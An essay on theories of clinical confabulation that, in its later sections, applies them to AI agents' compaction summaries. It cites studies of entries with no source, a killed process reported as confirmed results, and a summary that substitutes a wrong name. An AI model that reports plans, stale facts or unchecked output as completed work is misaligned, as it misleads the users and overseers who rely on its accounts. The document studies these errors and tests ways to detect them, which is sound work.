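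The patient who could not respond to any cue in either version also confabulated least in daily life. Her search apparently retrieved so little that a faulty check had nothing to accept.

Other cases suggest that the search and the check can fail separately. A patient with damage to the upper, outer part of the right frontal lobe gave fewer and less detailed answers than the controls but did not confabulate. Moscovitch suggests that this region may start the search, while the ventromedial cortex does more of the checking. In most confabulating patients, free recall is very poor but recognition is normal, because in a recognition test the item itself acts as a strong cue. In 1990, Delbecq-Derouesné and colleagues described a patient with the opposite pattern, who recalled a normal amount of correct material, along with many false additions, but did badly at recognition and accepted many items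 that had not appeared before. Moscovitch explains this as a working search followed by a failed check, though he concedes that he arrived at this explanation after the fact.

### Familiar stories and ready-made sentences

Gilboa, Moscovitch and their colleagues tested the account more directly in 2006. They compared four confabulating ACoA patients with eight ACoA patients who did not confabulate and 16 healthy people, though not everyone took part in every experiment. The first experiment used Schnider's picture-recognition task, and the other two examined how people search memory and check what they retrieve.

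In Experiment 2, people retold fairy tales and Bible stories. Most people learn these in childhood and hear them many times, so retelling one does not depend on remembering a particular day. Only the confabulating patients regularly imported details from other stories or added idiosyncratic ones. Moscovitch's earlier patient had done both in his version of David and Goliath, bringing in Jesus from another part of the Bible and adding a rifle. Such errors show that confabulation extends beyond a patient's own past, but not whether the search or the check failed. A storyteller has to find each episode in turn, keep similar stories apart and notice mistakes, so a fault in either step could cause these errors.

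In Experiment 3, people read sentences and judged whether each was true. This removed most of the search, because each sentence supplied both the cue and a proposed answer, and people only had to decide whether to accept it. Only the confabulating patients accepted implausible events from their own lives, and they did so with high confidence. A failed search therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Their confidence also matters because a person who guesses from a weak memory should be unsure. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* (2018) traces the debate about this region's role in monitoring memories to patients' confidence in their confabulations.

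An experimenter could give an agent the same kind of test by showing it a finished line from its summary, together with the log, and asking only whether the line is accurate.

Irene Kan and colleagues (2010) looked for the same weakness in general knowledge, using the semantic illusion task, in which questions contain a mistake. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many healthy people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Catching the error requires checking the question against what one knows, and Kan and colleagues found that confabulating patients were unusually poor at this. The result supports the view that the monitoring failure extends beyond personal memories. It also suggests that the failure is partly a matter of degree, since healthy people make such errors too.

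### Where the false content comes from

A faulty check explains why a patient accepts a false memory, but not why he produces that particular one. False memories most often come from habit, at least among patients who act on them. According to the strategic retrieval model, this is because a vague cue matches a routine the person has repeated hundreds of times better than it matches one particular day, so the search returns the routine. A schema, or general outline of how such events usually go, can then supply the missing details.

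Other material comes from recent conversation, earlier tests or the immediate surroundings, such as the painting that prompted one patient's stories of life at sea. Moscovitch also counts patients' past thoughts and current musings as sources, so a patient may remember doing something he had only considered.

Researchers disagree about whether patients ever invent anything outright. Moscovitch calls fantastic confabulations true inventions, whereas Schnider (2003), in *Spontaneous Confabulation and the Adaptation of Thought to Ongoing Reality*, holds that even stories that seem invented contain elements of real events. Both may be right, since a patient can combine pieces of real events into an account of one that never happened.

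Wishes are the most disputed source. *False selves and fading selves*, on The Brains Blog, describes a patient of the psychologist Aikaterini Fotopoulou who remembered his hospital stays as holidays in exclusive resorts. Fotopoulou's doctoral thesis, *Confabulation: Constructing motivated memories*, examined 13 patients with severe confabulation. Patients with damage on both sides of the brain showed a positive bias in their spontaneous confabulations. In a story-recall experiment, patients with damage on one side also distorted memories in their own favour, but their confabulations differed in emotional tone.

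Fotopoulou, Conway and colleagues (2008), in *Self-serving confabulation in prose recall*, found a narrower bias. They asked confabulating amnesics, other amnesics and healthy people to retell short stories with positive, negative or neutral plots, and told them to relate some stories to themselves and others to someone else. The two patient groups recalled equally little. The confabulating patients distorted only negative stories about themselves in a positive direction, retelling them in a way that made themselves look better. This bias did not correlate significantly with the patients' reported mood.

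Fotopoulou and colleagues include wishes in the retrieval account. They propose that when control over retrieval is poor, motives have more influence than usual over which memories come back, exaggerating a self-serving bias found in everyone. Personality might then affect who confabulates. Moscovitch cites a 1975 study by Guido Gainotti, in which patients with dementia were two or three times as likely to confabulate if they had a long-standing habit of denying or rationalising illness and a need for prestige and dominance. It was unknown whether this applies to people with brain injuries.

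There is less evidence for a general preference for pleasant memories. Bajo, Fleminger and Kopelman (2010), in *Confabulations are emotionally charged, but not always for the best*, collected true and false memories from 24 patients with memory disorders, and two judges rated each memory as pleasant, neutral or unpleasant. Many were neutral. Confabulations were emotional more often than true memories, but the emotion could be pleasant or unpleasant, whether or not the damage reached the ventromedial cortex. Patients' moods also correlated with the tone of their memories, both true and false. These findings differ from Fotopoulou's, perhaps because Bajo's patients were recalling their own lives instead of retelling a story they had just heard. Dalla Barba and La Corte accept that some confabulations have a motive but also point to cases with dark content.

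Liverani, Manuel and colleagues (2016), in *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, recorded electrical brain activity in 19 healthy adults who had to say whether a photograph had already appeared in the current round of a test, ignoring any familiarity left over from the previous round. Patients who act on false memories tend to fail this task. When photographs first appeared in the second round, accuracy was 96.2% for pleasant pictures and 96.7% for neutral ones. Pleasant pictures altered the brain's response, but the electrical signal associated with rejecting old familiarity was equally strong for both kinds. Pleasantness therefore did not seem to interfere with the process that these patients lack. However, the pleasant pictures were also calmer than the neutral ones, and a photograph of a landscape is a weak substitute for a wish about one's own life. At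 most, the experiment is evidence against wishful thinking as an explanation of why patients lose track of the present. Wishes could still affect what they believe instead.

### Is a failed quick check enough?

Gilboa and colleagues concluded from their 2006 results that failure of the quick check is both necessary and sufficient for this kind of confabulation. This strong claim means that every patient who confabulates in this way has the failure, and that every patient with the failure will confabulate.

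Their samples were too small to establish either claim. Even if all four confabulating patients had failed the quick check, that result would be compatible, at the usual 5% threshold, with a true failure rate among confabulators as low as just under one half. If all eight of the other ACoA patients had passed, the true failure rate among ACoA patients who do not confabulate could still be as high as about 31%. The uncertainty is greater than these figures suggest because some people missed some of the experiments.

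Gilboa and colleagues did not observe the feeling of rightness directly, a problem that a bigger sample would not solve. They inferred its failure from patients' confident acceptance of false events, which is very close to the symptom they wanted to explain. People judging a sentence also have time to think about it, so a patient who accepts a false one might have a faulty quick check, a faulty slow check, or a working slow check that he didn't use. Researchers would need to measure the early feeling independently of the person's final answer.

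Brain imaging offers partial support. In *Distinct roles for lateral and medial rostral prefrontal cortex in source monitoring* (2008), Turner, Simons and colleagues scanned healthy people who had to remember whether they had perceived an item or only imagined it. Participants with less activity in a rear, lower part of the ventromedial cortex more often took imagined items for perceived ones. Turner and colleagues mention a feeling-of-rightness process as one possible explanation but say the region's exact role is unclear. The finding is a correlation across participants, so it does not show that low activity caused the mistakes.

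Some patients also conflict with the claim that a faulty check is enough on its own to cause confabulation. The woman who could not answer any of Moscovitch's cue words presumably had a faulty check, but she confabulated little because nothing came to mind. Retrieval must at least supply a false memory for the check to miss. The severity of confabulation seems to depend on other abilities as well. Bajo, Fleminger and colleagues (2017), in *Confabulation: what is associated with its rise and fall?*, followed patients with brain injuries for nine months. The best predictors of severity at the start were poor memory, especially for the patient's own life, and errors on executive tests, particularly those that asked for estimates, such as how fast a horse can gallop. Confabulation declined as these abilities improved. Making a sensible estimate requires rejecting implausible numbers, so the result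 suggests that the slow check plays a part.

Necessity is harder to test, because the model can explain so many kinds of error. The Psychologist reports that Zannino's team argued against a close link between confabulation and recollection because M.L. also made errors outside memory. A defender of the model could reply that she failed to frame the task. *Confabulations (II)* regards the model's ability to absorb elements of other theories as a strength, but a model is difficult to refute when almost any mistake can be attributed to one of its steps. The claim about the quick check is easier to refute. A patient who confabulated freely, but whose early sense of right and wrong memories was normal on an independent test, would disprove it.

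## Rival accounts: confusion about the present, time and source

An accurate memory can still be a bad guide to what to do next. The lawyer with encephalitis who searched the hospital for her files really was a lawyer, and the retired psychiatrist who kept walking out of therapy really had treated patients. Both treated that part of their lives as current. The strategic retrieval account explains confabulation as a failure to find and check the right memory. Armin Schnider thinks that patients like these have specifically lost the ability to tell whether a memory concerns the present. Gianfranco Dalla Barba blames a distorted sense of personal time, and the psychologist Marcia Johnson blames a failure to judge where a memory came from.

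### A filter that acts before recognition

Schnider calls the lost ability reality filtering and places it in the rear, inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex. The filter produces a signal when an activated memory does not relate to the present, and any thought that triggers no signal is treated as current. If damage removes the signal, every memory, passing thought and plan feels current. Some of these do fit the patient's real situation, so he may behave sensibly at one moment and set off for an imaginary meeting the next.

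The evidence on timing comes from scalp electrode recordings of healthy volunteers, who saw the same pictures in two rounds, in a different order each time, and said whether each picture had already appeared in the current round. In the second round, a picture could look familiar but be new to that round. At 200 to 300 milliseconds, these first appearances lacked a negative voltage over the front of the head that all the other pictures produced. In the first round, which requires only ordinary recognition, responses to new and repeated pictures began to differ at around 400 to 600 milliseconds. Schnider concludes that the orbitofrontal cortex determines whether a memory concerns the present before the person recognises exactly what the memory is.

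In his model, the signal briefly stops large areas of cortex from becoming active together. The person then recognises the thought and stores it again, this time as either real or only a thought. Without the filter, a patient would store a passing idea as real, which could explain why some patients later remember things they had only talked about as if they had happened.

The timing is less exact than it appears in the model. Liverani and colleagues found the same frontal difference later, at about 250 to 380 milliseconds. The recordings also come from healthy people, and Schnider calls the part of his model about patients hypothetical.

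Reality filtering, like the feeling of rightness, is early and preconscious, but it checks whether a memory applies to the present rather than whether it is correct. The lawyer's memories of court could be correct in every detail and still not apply to today. Schnider's group has some evidence that the brain makes the two checks separately. When volunteers had to notice that a picture merely resembled an earlier one, their brains also produced a signal at 200 to 300 milliseconds, but its polarity was opposite to that of the reality-filtering signal.

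### Learning that something no longer holds

The psychiatrist never found the patients she expected, and she should have learned from each failure that she no longer worked at the clinic. Animals learn from such failures through extinction, in which they give up a response once it stops bringing a reward. Schnider proposes that reality filtering grew out of this ability, which even sea slugs and fruit flies have.

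The proposal rests partly on research with monkeys. Damage to the region corresponding to the supposed site of the human filter impaired extinction, the ability to stop responding to a cue that no longer brings a reward. Damage elsewhere in the prefrontal lobes did not have this specific effect. Many neurons in the region also fire when an expected reward fails to arrive, and Schnider suggests that the human brain uses the same signal to mark a memory as not belonging to the present. The reward itself seems to matter little. The human orbitofrontal cortex also responds when people anticipate neutral events, and in one experiment a missing reward activated the rear of this cortex only when people had to change their behaviour.

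Schnider's group tested patients with a prediction game. Two faces appeared on a screen, and the patient had to say which one would have a black disk on its nose. The disk normally stayed with the same face, but after four to six correct choices it did not appear. This meant that it had moved to the other face and the patient should switch. In the group's first study with this game, patients who confused reality learned where the disk was as well as other amnesics did but had more trouble switching after it disappeared.

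In the later study of 29 amnesic patients, Nahum and colleagues found that those who acted on their false memories chose the old face again after 74% of the trials in which the disk had disappeared, compared with 24% for the other amnesics. Using this error rate and delayed recall of a word list, the researchers correctly classified all ten patients who acted on false memories and 89% of the rest. However, they derived the rule from these same patients, so it would probably do less well with new ones. Ten of the 29 had also taken part in the earlier study. This time the confabulating group was also slightly worse at the basic task, more often abandoning a face that had just shown the disk, so their difficulty may not have been purely one of extinction.

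A further problem is that an injury to the orbitofrontal cortex could impair extinction and cause confabulation by damaging separate mechanisms that happen to lie close together.

Drug research offers evidence that doesn't depend on lesions. When an expected reward fails to arrive, neurons that release the chemical messenger dopamine briefly fire less. Too much dopamine might hide this dip and weaken the filter. Schnider and his colleagues gave healthy volunteers a very difficult version of the picture task. The volunteers wrongly reported repetitions more often after taking L-DOPA, which the brain converts to dopamine, than after taking risperidone, which blocks dopamine's effects. That comparison alone can't show whether L-DOPA harmed performance or risperidone improved it, but either would mean that dopamine affects performance on the task. Patients with schizophrenia who were actively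 hallucinating also failed a version of the task. The drug result does not show that dopamine contributes to confabulation after an aneurysm.

### The picture task and its score

The picture task began as an extension of the recognition test that Schnider and colleagues used in 1996 to find out whether confabulating patients could store new information. About an hour after the first round, they showed patients the same pictures again, telling them to forget the earlier round and report only repetitions within the new one. Pictures repeated in the first round now appeared once, and some that had appeared once now came up repeatedly.

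The score, called temporal context confusion (TCC), measures how much worse a person gets in the second round:

TCC = FP2/Hits2 − FP1/Hits1

A hit is a repetition that the person correctly recognises. A false positive (FP) is a picture that the person reports as a repetition when it first appears in a round. The numbers 1 and 2 refer to the rounds. Dividing by the hits adjusts for differences in overall recognition and in readiness to say "yes". Subtracting the first-round ratio removes errors that the person would have made anyway, leaving those that probably come from confusing the two rounds.

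In 1996, all five confabulators who took the test scored higher than every other amnesic patient and every healthy person. The three patients with the most severe confabulation had the highest scores, and the patient with the mildest scored close to the other amnesics. The amnesics who did not act on false memories scored no worse than healthy people. The sixth confabulator, a woman whose stroke had cut off the orbitofrontal cortex from the thalamus, was no longer available, but she had failed a related test. She had learned one word list two hours before that test and another one hour before. She could recognise the words but could not say which she had learned first.

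Schnider and colleagues originally concluded that these patients could not recognise the order in which they had stored information. Schnider's later interpretation is narrower. To do the task, a person only needs to know that an earlier event does not belong to the current round, not when it happened.

The score also tracks patients' recovery. Schnider reports that when individual patients regained the ability to reject pictures from the earlier round, they stopped confabulating and regained their orientation. In the 2012 study, patients with higher TCC scores knew less about the date, the place and their own situation (r = −0.80). This correlation partly reflects the difference between the groups, because the researchers had selected only disoriented patients for the confabulating group. Even so, the link between a simple picture test and whether patients know they are in hospital is hard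 to dismiss.

Asaf Gilboa, Morris Moscovitch and their colleagues obtained a much less tidy result in 2006. They gave the task to ACoA patients with and without confabulation and to healthy people. On average, the eight non-confabulating patients made 2.88 false positives and 34.75 hits in the first round. In the second, they made 17.00 false positives and 29.63 hits. Their score was therefore about:

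17.00/29.63 − 2.88/34.75 ≈ 0.574 − 0.083 ≈ 0.49

Schnider's group had previously found scores of at least 0.3 only in patients who acted on their confabulations.

| Study | Group | TCC |
|---|---|---|
| Nahum and colleagues, 2012 | Amnesics who acted on false memories | 0.52 |
| Nahum and colleagues, 2012 | Other amnesics | 0.18 |
| Gilboa and colleagues, 2006 | Confabulating ACoA patients | 0.66 |
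| Gilboa and colleagues, 2006 | Non-confabulating ACoA patients | 0.49 |
| Gilboa and colleagues, 2006 | Healthy people | 0.13 |

Gilboa's eight non-confabulating ACoA patients scored nearly as high as the confabulating patients in Geneva, and six of them scored as high as the confabulators in Gilboa's own study. A doctor who used the test to identify confabulators would have misclassified most of these eight patients.

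Schnider replies that his group always compared patients whose amnesia was equally severe. He accepts that the task may predict poorly when researchers select patients by the cause of their brain damage rather than the severity of their deficits, as Gilboa's group did. Similarly, Nahum and colleagues found that poor delayed recall helped to identify the confabulators even within their severely amnesic sample. A patient whose filter fails might avoid confabulating if he can still remember what the nurse told him that morning.

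This defence is reasonable, but it weakens the theory, because it means failed filtering produces confabulation only when memory loss is also severe. Researchers can test the defence by checking whether non-confabulating patients with high TCC scores have better recall than confabulators with similar scores. They should also give the non-confabulating patients the face game, which in Geneva predicted confabulation better than the picture task did. If non-confabulating patients in a group like Gilboa's failed that too, the evidence against the filter account would be stronger.

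The task can also miss patients who are confused. Someone who stores almost nothing from the first round has nothing to confuse with the second. Schnider reports that such patients still failed the face game. Another patient became so suspicious of the second round that he denied every repetition. His usual confusion appeared when the examiners repeated the task and told him that correct recognitions would count too.

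Schnider does not claim that a faulty filter explains all confabulation. Only a fairly small proportion of patients who give false answers to questions have one. A few patients fail the filtering tasks, are disoriented and behave as if they were not in hospital, but hardly speak and so never tell a false story. Schnider sees the confusion about reality as the disorder and confabulation as the patient's honest report of how the world seems to him.

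### Habits mistaken for events

Dalla Barba and La Corte start from the observation that patients who confabulate most often mistake habits and repeated events for one specific event. They call these errors "habits confabulations". A man who went to work every weekday for 30 years might say that he went yesterday, is at work now and will go tomorrow. Each statement would once have been true on an ordinary day.

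To explain this, they distinguish two ways of being aware of something. Knowing consciousness deals with impersonal facts, such as who was once president of the United States. Temporal consciousness gives people the experience of remembering their own past, being oriented in the present and anticipating their own future. A person can be aware of a pen in either way, as one pen among many or as the particular pen he bought last week and will use this afternoon to sign a cheque. In healthy people, temporal consciousness picks out the particular thing or event. They argue that in confabulating patients it still works but presents a general routine as a unique event.

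Dalla Barba and La Corte hold that the traces events leave in the brain contain no information about time. Consciousness has to supply it, and the hippocampus makes this possible. Their theory differs from the psychiatrist van der Horst's 1932 proposal that memories carry time labels, which confabulating patients have lost. In Dalla Barba and La Corte's view, a patient whose hippocampi are completely destroyed loses temporal consciousness and has no personal past or future to confabulate about. Such a patient may still suggest a likely medical breakthrough of the next ten years, but cannot imagine a specific event in his own future.

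Their main evidence is that confabulation affects all three parts of personal time. On a set of tests called the Confabulation Battery, 20 patients with various kinds of brain damage gave false answers about the past, present and future. One patient, M.B., said he was looking forward to the end of a testing session because he had to buy new clothes and had not managed to get to the shop the day before. He then tried to leave his room, saying that a taxi was waiting downstairs. A theory that covered only recall of the past would not explain this false belief about the present.

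Schnider considers this idea compatible with his own but complains that its proponents never proposed an experiment to test it. The complaint is only partly fair, since Dalla Barba and La Corte do say what would refute their claim about the hippocampus. But the central idea, that patients confuse the routine with the unique, is hard to distinguish from its rivals because all three accounts predict many confabulations about work and family meals. The retrieval account predicts them because a vague cue matches a routine best, and the filter account because an old routine comes to mind often and nothing marks it as out of date.

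The picture task slightly favors Schnider's account. Many of the pictures that patients wrongly carried over into the second round had appeared only once in the first, so patients can confuse past and present without relying on habit. An experimenter could test this further by presenting some material many times and other material once, then making both irrelevant before the test. Dalla Barba's account would gain support if patients mainly carried over the repeated material while healthy people with equally strong memories of it did not.

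### Words heard and words imagined

Johnson's source-monitoring account covers a wider range of mistakes. People have to work out whether a memory comes from something they saw, heard, dreamed, planned or imagined, and when and where it happened. A confabulating patient gets this wrong, and might remember planning a trip but believe that he took it.

The first careful test on a confabulating patient went against the theory. In a 1997 study cited by Nahum and colleagues, Johnson and her colleagues gave source-memory tasks to a confabulating patient and to patients who did not confabulate, and the confabulating patient did no worse than the others. Schnider says his own unpublished results agree. He argues that such tasks require slow, conscious effort and depend on the upper, outer frontal lobes, whereas the filter acts early and without effort.

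In *Spontaneous confabulation, temporal context confusion and reality monitoring* (2010), Turner, Cipolotti and Shallice reached a different result with three confabulating ACoA patients. They reproduced Schnider's findings with a version of his picture task, then gave the patients a task that asked directly when they had encountered an item. If old memories were intruding into the present, the patients should have assigned earlier items to the current part of the test, but there was no sign that they did. In a third task, which required them to distinguish words they had heard from words they had only imagined, they tended to mistake imagined words for heard ones. ACoA patients who did not confabulate did not show this tendency.

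Turner and colleagues conclude that the impairment is broader than a failure to suppress outdated memories. Confusion about time cannot explain why someone would think he had heard a word he had only imagined. The comparison with non-confabulating ACoA patients is especially useful because the picture task did badly on that comparison in Gilboa's study. The result also fits Turner's earlier brain scans of healthy people, which linked the same kind of error to low activity in part of the ventromedial cortex.

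Schnider's model can explain part of this. If an unfiltered thought goes into memory as though it were real, a patient might later believe that he had heard a word he only imagined. But the error would then occur while he was imagining the word, before anyone asked him about it. Testing patients immediately after each word, and again after a delay, might show when the error arises. The absence of intrusions in the task about time is harder for Schnider to explain, though he could reply that the task required a conscious judgement about the past. With only three patients, the evidence for either account is weak.

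### Which results separate the accounts

General knowledge is a good test of these accounts because the story of Noah's ark, for example, is not part of a person's past, present or future. On the retrieval account, patients can confabulate about such things whenever they search for the answer and fail to check it. The filter account gives no reason to expect this, and Dalla Barba and La Corte expect impersonal knowledge to remain relatively intact.

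The results are mixed. Confabulating patients made errors with fairy tales in Gilboa's study and with questions like the one about Moses in Irene Kan's *Memory monitoring failure in confabulation* (2010), and these errors support a broad failure of checking. But of the 19 Geneva patients who took Dalla Barba's questionnaire, 18 confabulated about personal matters and only five about general knowledge. Nahum and colleagues cite the lawyer with encephalitis to show that a patient can be severely confused about reality without confabulating about general knowledge at all. A defender of the retrieval account could answer that her general knowledge was strong enough to need little checking.

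The face game is clearer evidence for Schnider's account. The patient only has to change his choice when an expected disk does not appear, which requires no search through the past and no judgement about whether something was real or imagined. Neither Dalla Barba's account nor source monitoring gives a reason to expect trouble with this. The filter account predicted it in advance, and the difference in Geneva was strikingly large, though damage to neighbouring brain functions might explain some of it.

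Recordings of brain activity suggest that more than one account could be right. If the brain checks a memory's content separately from its relevance to the present, an injury could damage either process or both. Schnider accepts that in some patients both problems may affect whether they confabulate and what they say. The filter account seems to better explain why patients try to leave for work, while source monitoring or faulty checking seems to better explain many of the false details they add. Studies that give all of these tasks to the same patients, including non-confabulating patients with similar lesions and equally poor memory, would be far more informative than another small study of a single task.

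### What to look for in an agent's record

Each account suggests a different pattern of false entries. If an agent has trouble telling what is current, its record should contain statements that used to be true. For example, it might note that a server runs version 2 of a program, upgrade the server to version 3, and then write a summary that still gives version 2 as the current version. Schnider's group found a clearer filtering signal when old and new pictures were identical than when they were only similar, and Schnider infers that the filter is needed most when the present closely resembles the past. By analogy, these errors should be most common when two working sessions look alike.

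An experimenter could adapt the picture task by having an agent do similar jobs in two sessions and then record only what happened in the second. Events from the first session in the new record would count as false positives, and real events from the second as hits. The rate of false entries in the first session would be the baseline. The experimenter could adapt the face game by checking whether the agent's notes still list a web address as reliable after it has worked several times and then stopped working. Agents have an advantage over patients because a log can show the order and time of every step, provided that the summary keeps this information.

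The source-monitoring account suggests looking for plans recorded as done, such as a summary that reports a test result when the agent had only intended to run the tests. To measure this, someone would have to label each statement in the history as an intention, a guess or an actual result, then check which ones change category in the summary. Dalla Barba's account suggests a slightly different check. An agent that has run the tests after each of 20 changes could skip them after the 21st, without having stated any plan to run them. If the summary reports that the agent ran them after all 21 changes, it has filled in the missing run from the agent's routine.

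An agent with a general failure to reject false entries would show no such preference. It would accept stale facts, unfulfilled plans and invented results alike, along with planted entries that contradict the log or common knowledge. One false line is rarely enough to tell these patterns apart. "All tests pass" might have been true yesterday, might have been the plan for today, and might describe what usually happens after a change. The experimenter therefore needs histories that allow only one of these explanations.

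## How unsupported entries get into an agent's record

When a program compacts an agent's history, the model that writes the summary usually still has that history in its context window, because the program discards the older steps only afterwards. An amnesic patient, by contrast, has already lost the event when someone asks about it. Lost history therefore cannot explain a false entry in an agent's first summary, unless the program withheld part of it from the model.

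### One compaction, step by step

OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, is a convenient example because *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) reproduces its summarising instructions in full. Just before compaction, the agent's text consists of the task prompt, the previous summary if there is one, the steps since then, and the latest action with its result. Once the previous summary and the later steps exceed a set length, the program sends them to a summarising model along with the user's request. Min and Chen used the same model as agent and summariser, and set the limit at 4,096 tokens for one benchmark and 2,048 for another so that even fairly short tasks would require compaction.

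The summariser must write under five headings: decisions, open to-dos, constraints and rules, pending user requests, and exact identifiers. It must copy identifiers, such as file names, web addresses and dates, exactly. If there is an earlier summary, the summariser merges it with the new steps and drops stale or duplicate details.

The program then puts the user's task first under pending requests, adds as many as 12 missing identifiers from the last ten messages, and limits the summary to 16,000 characters. It also checks that all five headings are present, that the identifiers are included and that the task comes first. If the summary fails this check, the model gets one more attempt. After a second failure, the program cancels the compaction and keeps the history. The program doesn't check whether the summary is accurate, so a false statement under "decisions" can pass.

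Finally, the program discards the older steps, and the agent's next input is:

task prompt + new summary + latest action and result

As Tirmazi, Markelon and colleagues note in *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), discarded information no longer reaches the model in later steps of the session.

Other programs differ in what they give the summariser and what they restore. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) reports that Pi, another open-source program for coding agents, withholds the agent's reasoning from the summariser. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reloads the project's main instruction file and up to five recently changed files from disk, though it restores only the path of a file longer than 5,000 tokens. Instructions for particular folders are absorbed into the summary and reloaded only when Claude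 next opens a matching file.

Agents also learn different amounts about what has happened. Pi's message contains only a notice that a summary has replaced the earlier conversation. Claude Code's message also includes the location of the full transcript and a warning that the summary may be out of date, but it adds an instruction to continue "as if the break never happened".

### Plans without a source

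Min and Chen collected 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems. Eighteen ask for the decisions made so far, 17 ask for the remaining work, and 21 ask for at least one of the two. A summariser asked for the remaining work has to write what should happen next, which no tool result can establish. Its summary therefore mixes a record with a plan, and both appear as short bullet points in the same tone.

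Min and Chen tested how much of this had a source by running an agent on 90 tasks from AppWorld, a set of simulated applications such as messaging and payments. The agent used GPT-5.6 Luna and attempted each task three times, producing 667 summaries with 26,881 entries. An entry counted as supported if a tool result or the previous summary established it. A separate model, Jev, which returns a probability instead of text, scored every entry, and those below 0.5 counted as unsupported.

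| Heading | Entries | Unsupported | Approximate number unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% | 490 |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% | 460 |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% | 900 |
| Open to-dos | 2,600 | 67.7% | 1,760 |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% | 1,190 |
| All | 26,881 | 17.9% | 4,810 |

To-dos and pending requests make up 15% of the entries but about 61% of the unsupported ones. Entries that the summariser only had to copy down nearly always had a source.

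The percentages are upper bounds because Jev often marks supported entries as unsupported. In a sample of 300 decisions and to-dos, it marked as supported only 64.2% of the entries that annotators considered supported. The scoring also excludes the user's task as a source, because the agent can still read the task after compaction. An entry that repeats the task accurately can therefore count as unsupported. The figure of 86.1% is poor evidence of invention because OpenClaw itself puts the task at the top of the pending requests, so up to 667 of the 1,384 entries under that heading, almost half, may just be the task.

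The scoring can also undercount inventions because it treats the previous summary as a source, so an invention that the summariser copies forward will look supported the next time. This probably hides only a minority of cases, since 20.5% of the unsupported decisions and to-dos reappeared in the following summary. The summariser mostly wrote new unsupported entries at each compaction, and summaries contained about four on average from the first compaction onwards.

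### What the failed runs had in common

The agent failed in 44 of the 270 runs. Min and Chen excluded nine of these because the task's official solution was faulty. Language models following a written protocol traced each of the other 35 failures to the action responsible. In 29 of these runs, that action carried out a specific entry in the summary. Of these 29 entries, 22 had no support in any tool result, three contradicted tool results, and four were supported.

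In one task, a user wants to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The agent finds a note containing a list of movies, and then its history reaches the limit. The summariser adds the to-do "Send Leslie the comma-separated movie list by text message", which omits the condition that the titles should match the friend's request. The original instruction is still in the agent's context, but the agent follows the simpler to-do and sends every title in the note, including ones the friend had not asked for.

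Fifteen of the 29 entries changed a condition of the task in this way, and five added an output the task did not require. In one of those five, the user asked for a refund, and the summariser added a to-do to report the resulting transaction. The agent then submitted a number as its answer, though the task called for no answer. Three entries misstated facts. One of these gave a roommate's figure as $531.00, which did not match the transactions the agent had retrieved. The remaining six repeated one of the agent's earlier choices or presented a partial result as complete.

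Most of these entries are therefore plans or interpretations of the task, and few are invented events. The to-do about the movie list is a bad instruction, but it contains no false statement about the past. If we called it a confabulation, the word would apply to any careless paraphrase.

The count of 29 out of 35 also overstates how much harm the entries did. An agent normally works through its to-do list, so many of its successful actions would match an entry too. In the sample of decisions and to-dos, unsupported entries were correct almost as often as supported ones (90.6% against 92.2%). The failures were also not independent, since nine came from variants of a single task. On a separate set of 168 AppWorld tasks, the same agent failed 23.2% of its attempts with compaction and 15.9% with its full history, so some of the misreadings would probably have happened without a summary.

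### Deleting the entries that have no source

Min and Chen's remedy deletes entries from the finished summary and leaves the agent and the summariser unchanged. A program splits the summary into entries and searches the tool results by keyword for relevant passages. Jev receives the entries, these passages, the previous summary, the task and the latest step. For each entry, it estimates the probability that the entry contains information from a tool result or the previous summary, such as a name or a value, and is more than a plan or a reading of the task. The program keeps entries with a probability of at least 0.5 word for word and deletes the rest. The shortened summary also becomes the input for the next compaction.

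This helped in another task, where the agent had to repeat yesterday's habit log with one change, which the user stated as "I did not meditate today". The log records a yes or no for each habit, so the agent needed to change the meditation answer to "no". But the summariser recorded a decision to leave meditation out, and in two of three runs the agent deleted the line and failed. Jev gave the corresponding entry a score of 0.15. Without the entry, the agent went back to the user's own words and succeeded in all three runs.

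Min and Chen measured reliability as the share of tasks that the agent solved in all three of its attempts.

| Benchmark and model | Full history | OpenClaw summaries | Summaries after source check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6% | 64.3% | 73.2% |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8% | 55.4% | 62.5% |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8% | 68.4% | 73.7% |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6% | 74.7% | 76.8% |

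The gains are 15 and 12 more tasks out of 168 on AppWorld, and five and two out of 95 on OfficeBench, a set of office tasks. With MiniMax-M3, the average success rate on OfficeBench fell by one point. The deleted entries explain only part of the improvement. Of the ten AppWorld tasks where the check helped GPT-5.6 Luna most, Min and Chen could trace the earlier failure to an unsupported entry in four. When they replaced Jev with the agent's own model, reliability was lower than with unchecked summaries in three of the four settings.

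The check also depends on the agent still being able to see the task, because the agent needs something correct to fall back on. In a long conversation, the user's earlier messages would have to count as sources too. The check would still keep a false entry that cites a source, such as a summary that draws the wrong conclusion from a real result.

### A killed process and a fabricated name

Tamba (2026), in *Compaction as Epistemic Failure*, documents a clearer kind of false event in Claude Code. A long command prints progress to the screen but exceeds its time limit before saving its results, so the system kills it and marks this with exit code 143. The compaction summary still records the lines on the screen as confirmed results, and later sessions inherit them without rechecking.

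A blog article about the report, also titled *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026), describes a case in which the output file contained eleven error messages and no successful entries. Tamba found four instances of the error in one 48-hour workflow but does not estimate how common it is. He compares it to confusing a reading on an instrument's display with a reading in its data log.

The summariser based these results on lines that had appeared on the screen, but it was wrong about what the lines proved. Min and Chen's check would probably let such an entry through, because screen output is a tool result and the entry therefore has a source. To catch the error, a program would have to read the exit code or open the output file.

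Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Slipstream*, describe a summary that replaced one person with another. An agent was looking for a publication about sideshow performers, one of whom was 18 inches tall. It had already identified him as Tom Thumb, but the summary gave his name as Jeffrey Hudson, and the agent spent the rest of the task searching for the wrong man. Hudson was a dwarf at the English court in the seventeenth century, so the name may have come from the model's general knowledge.

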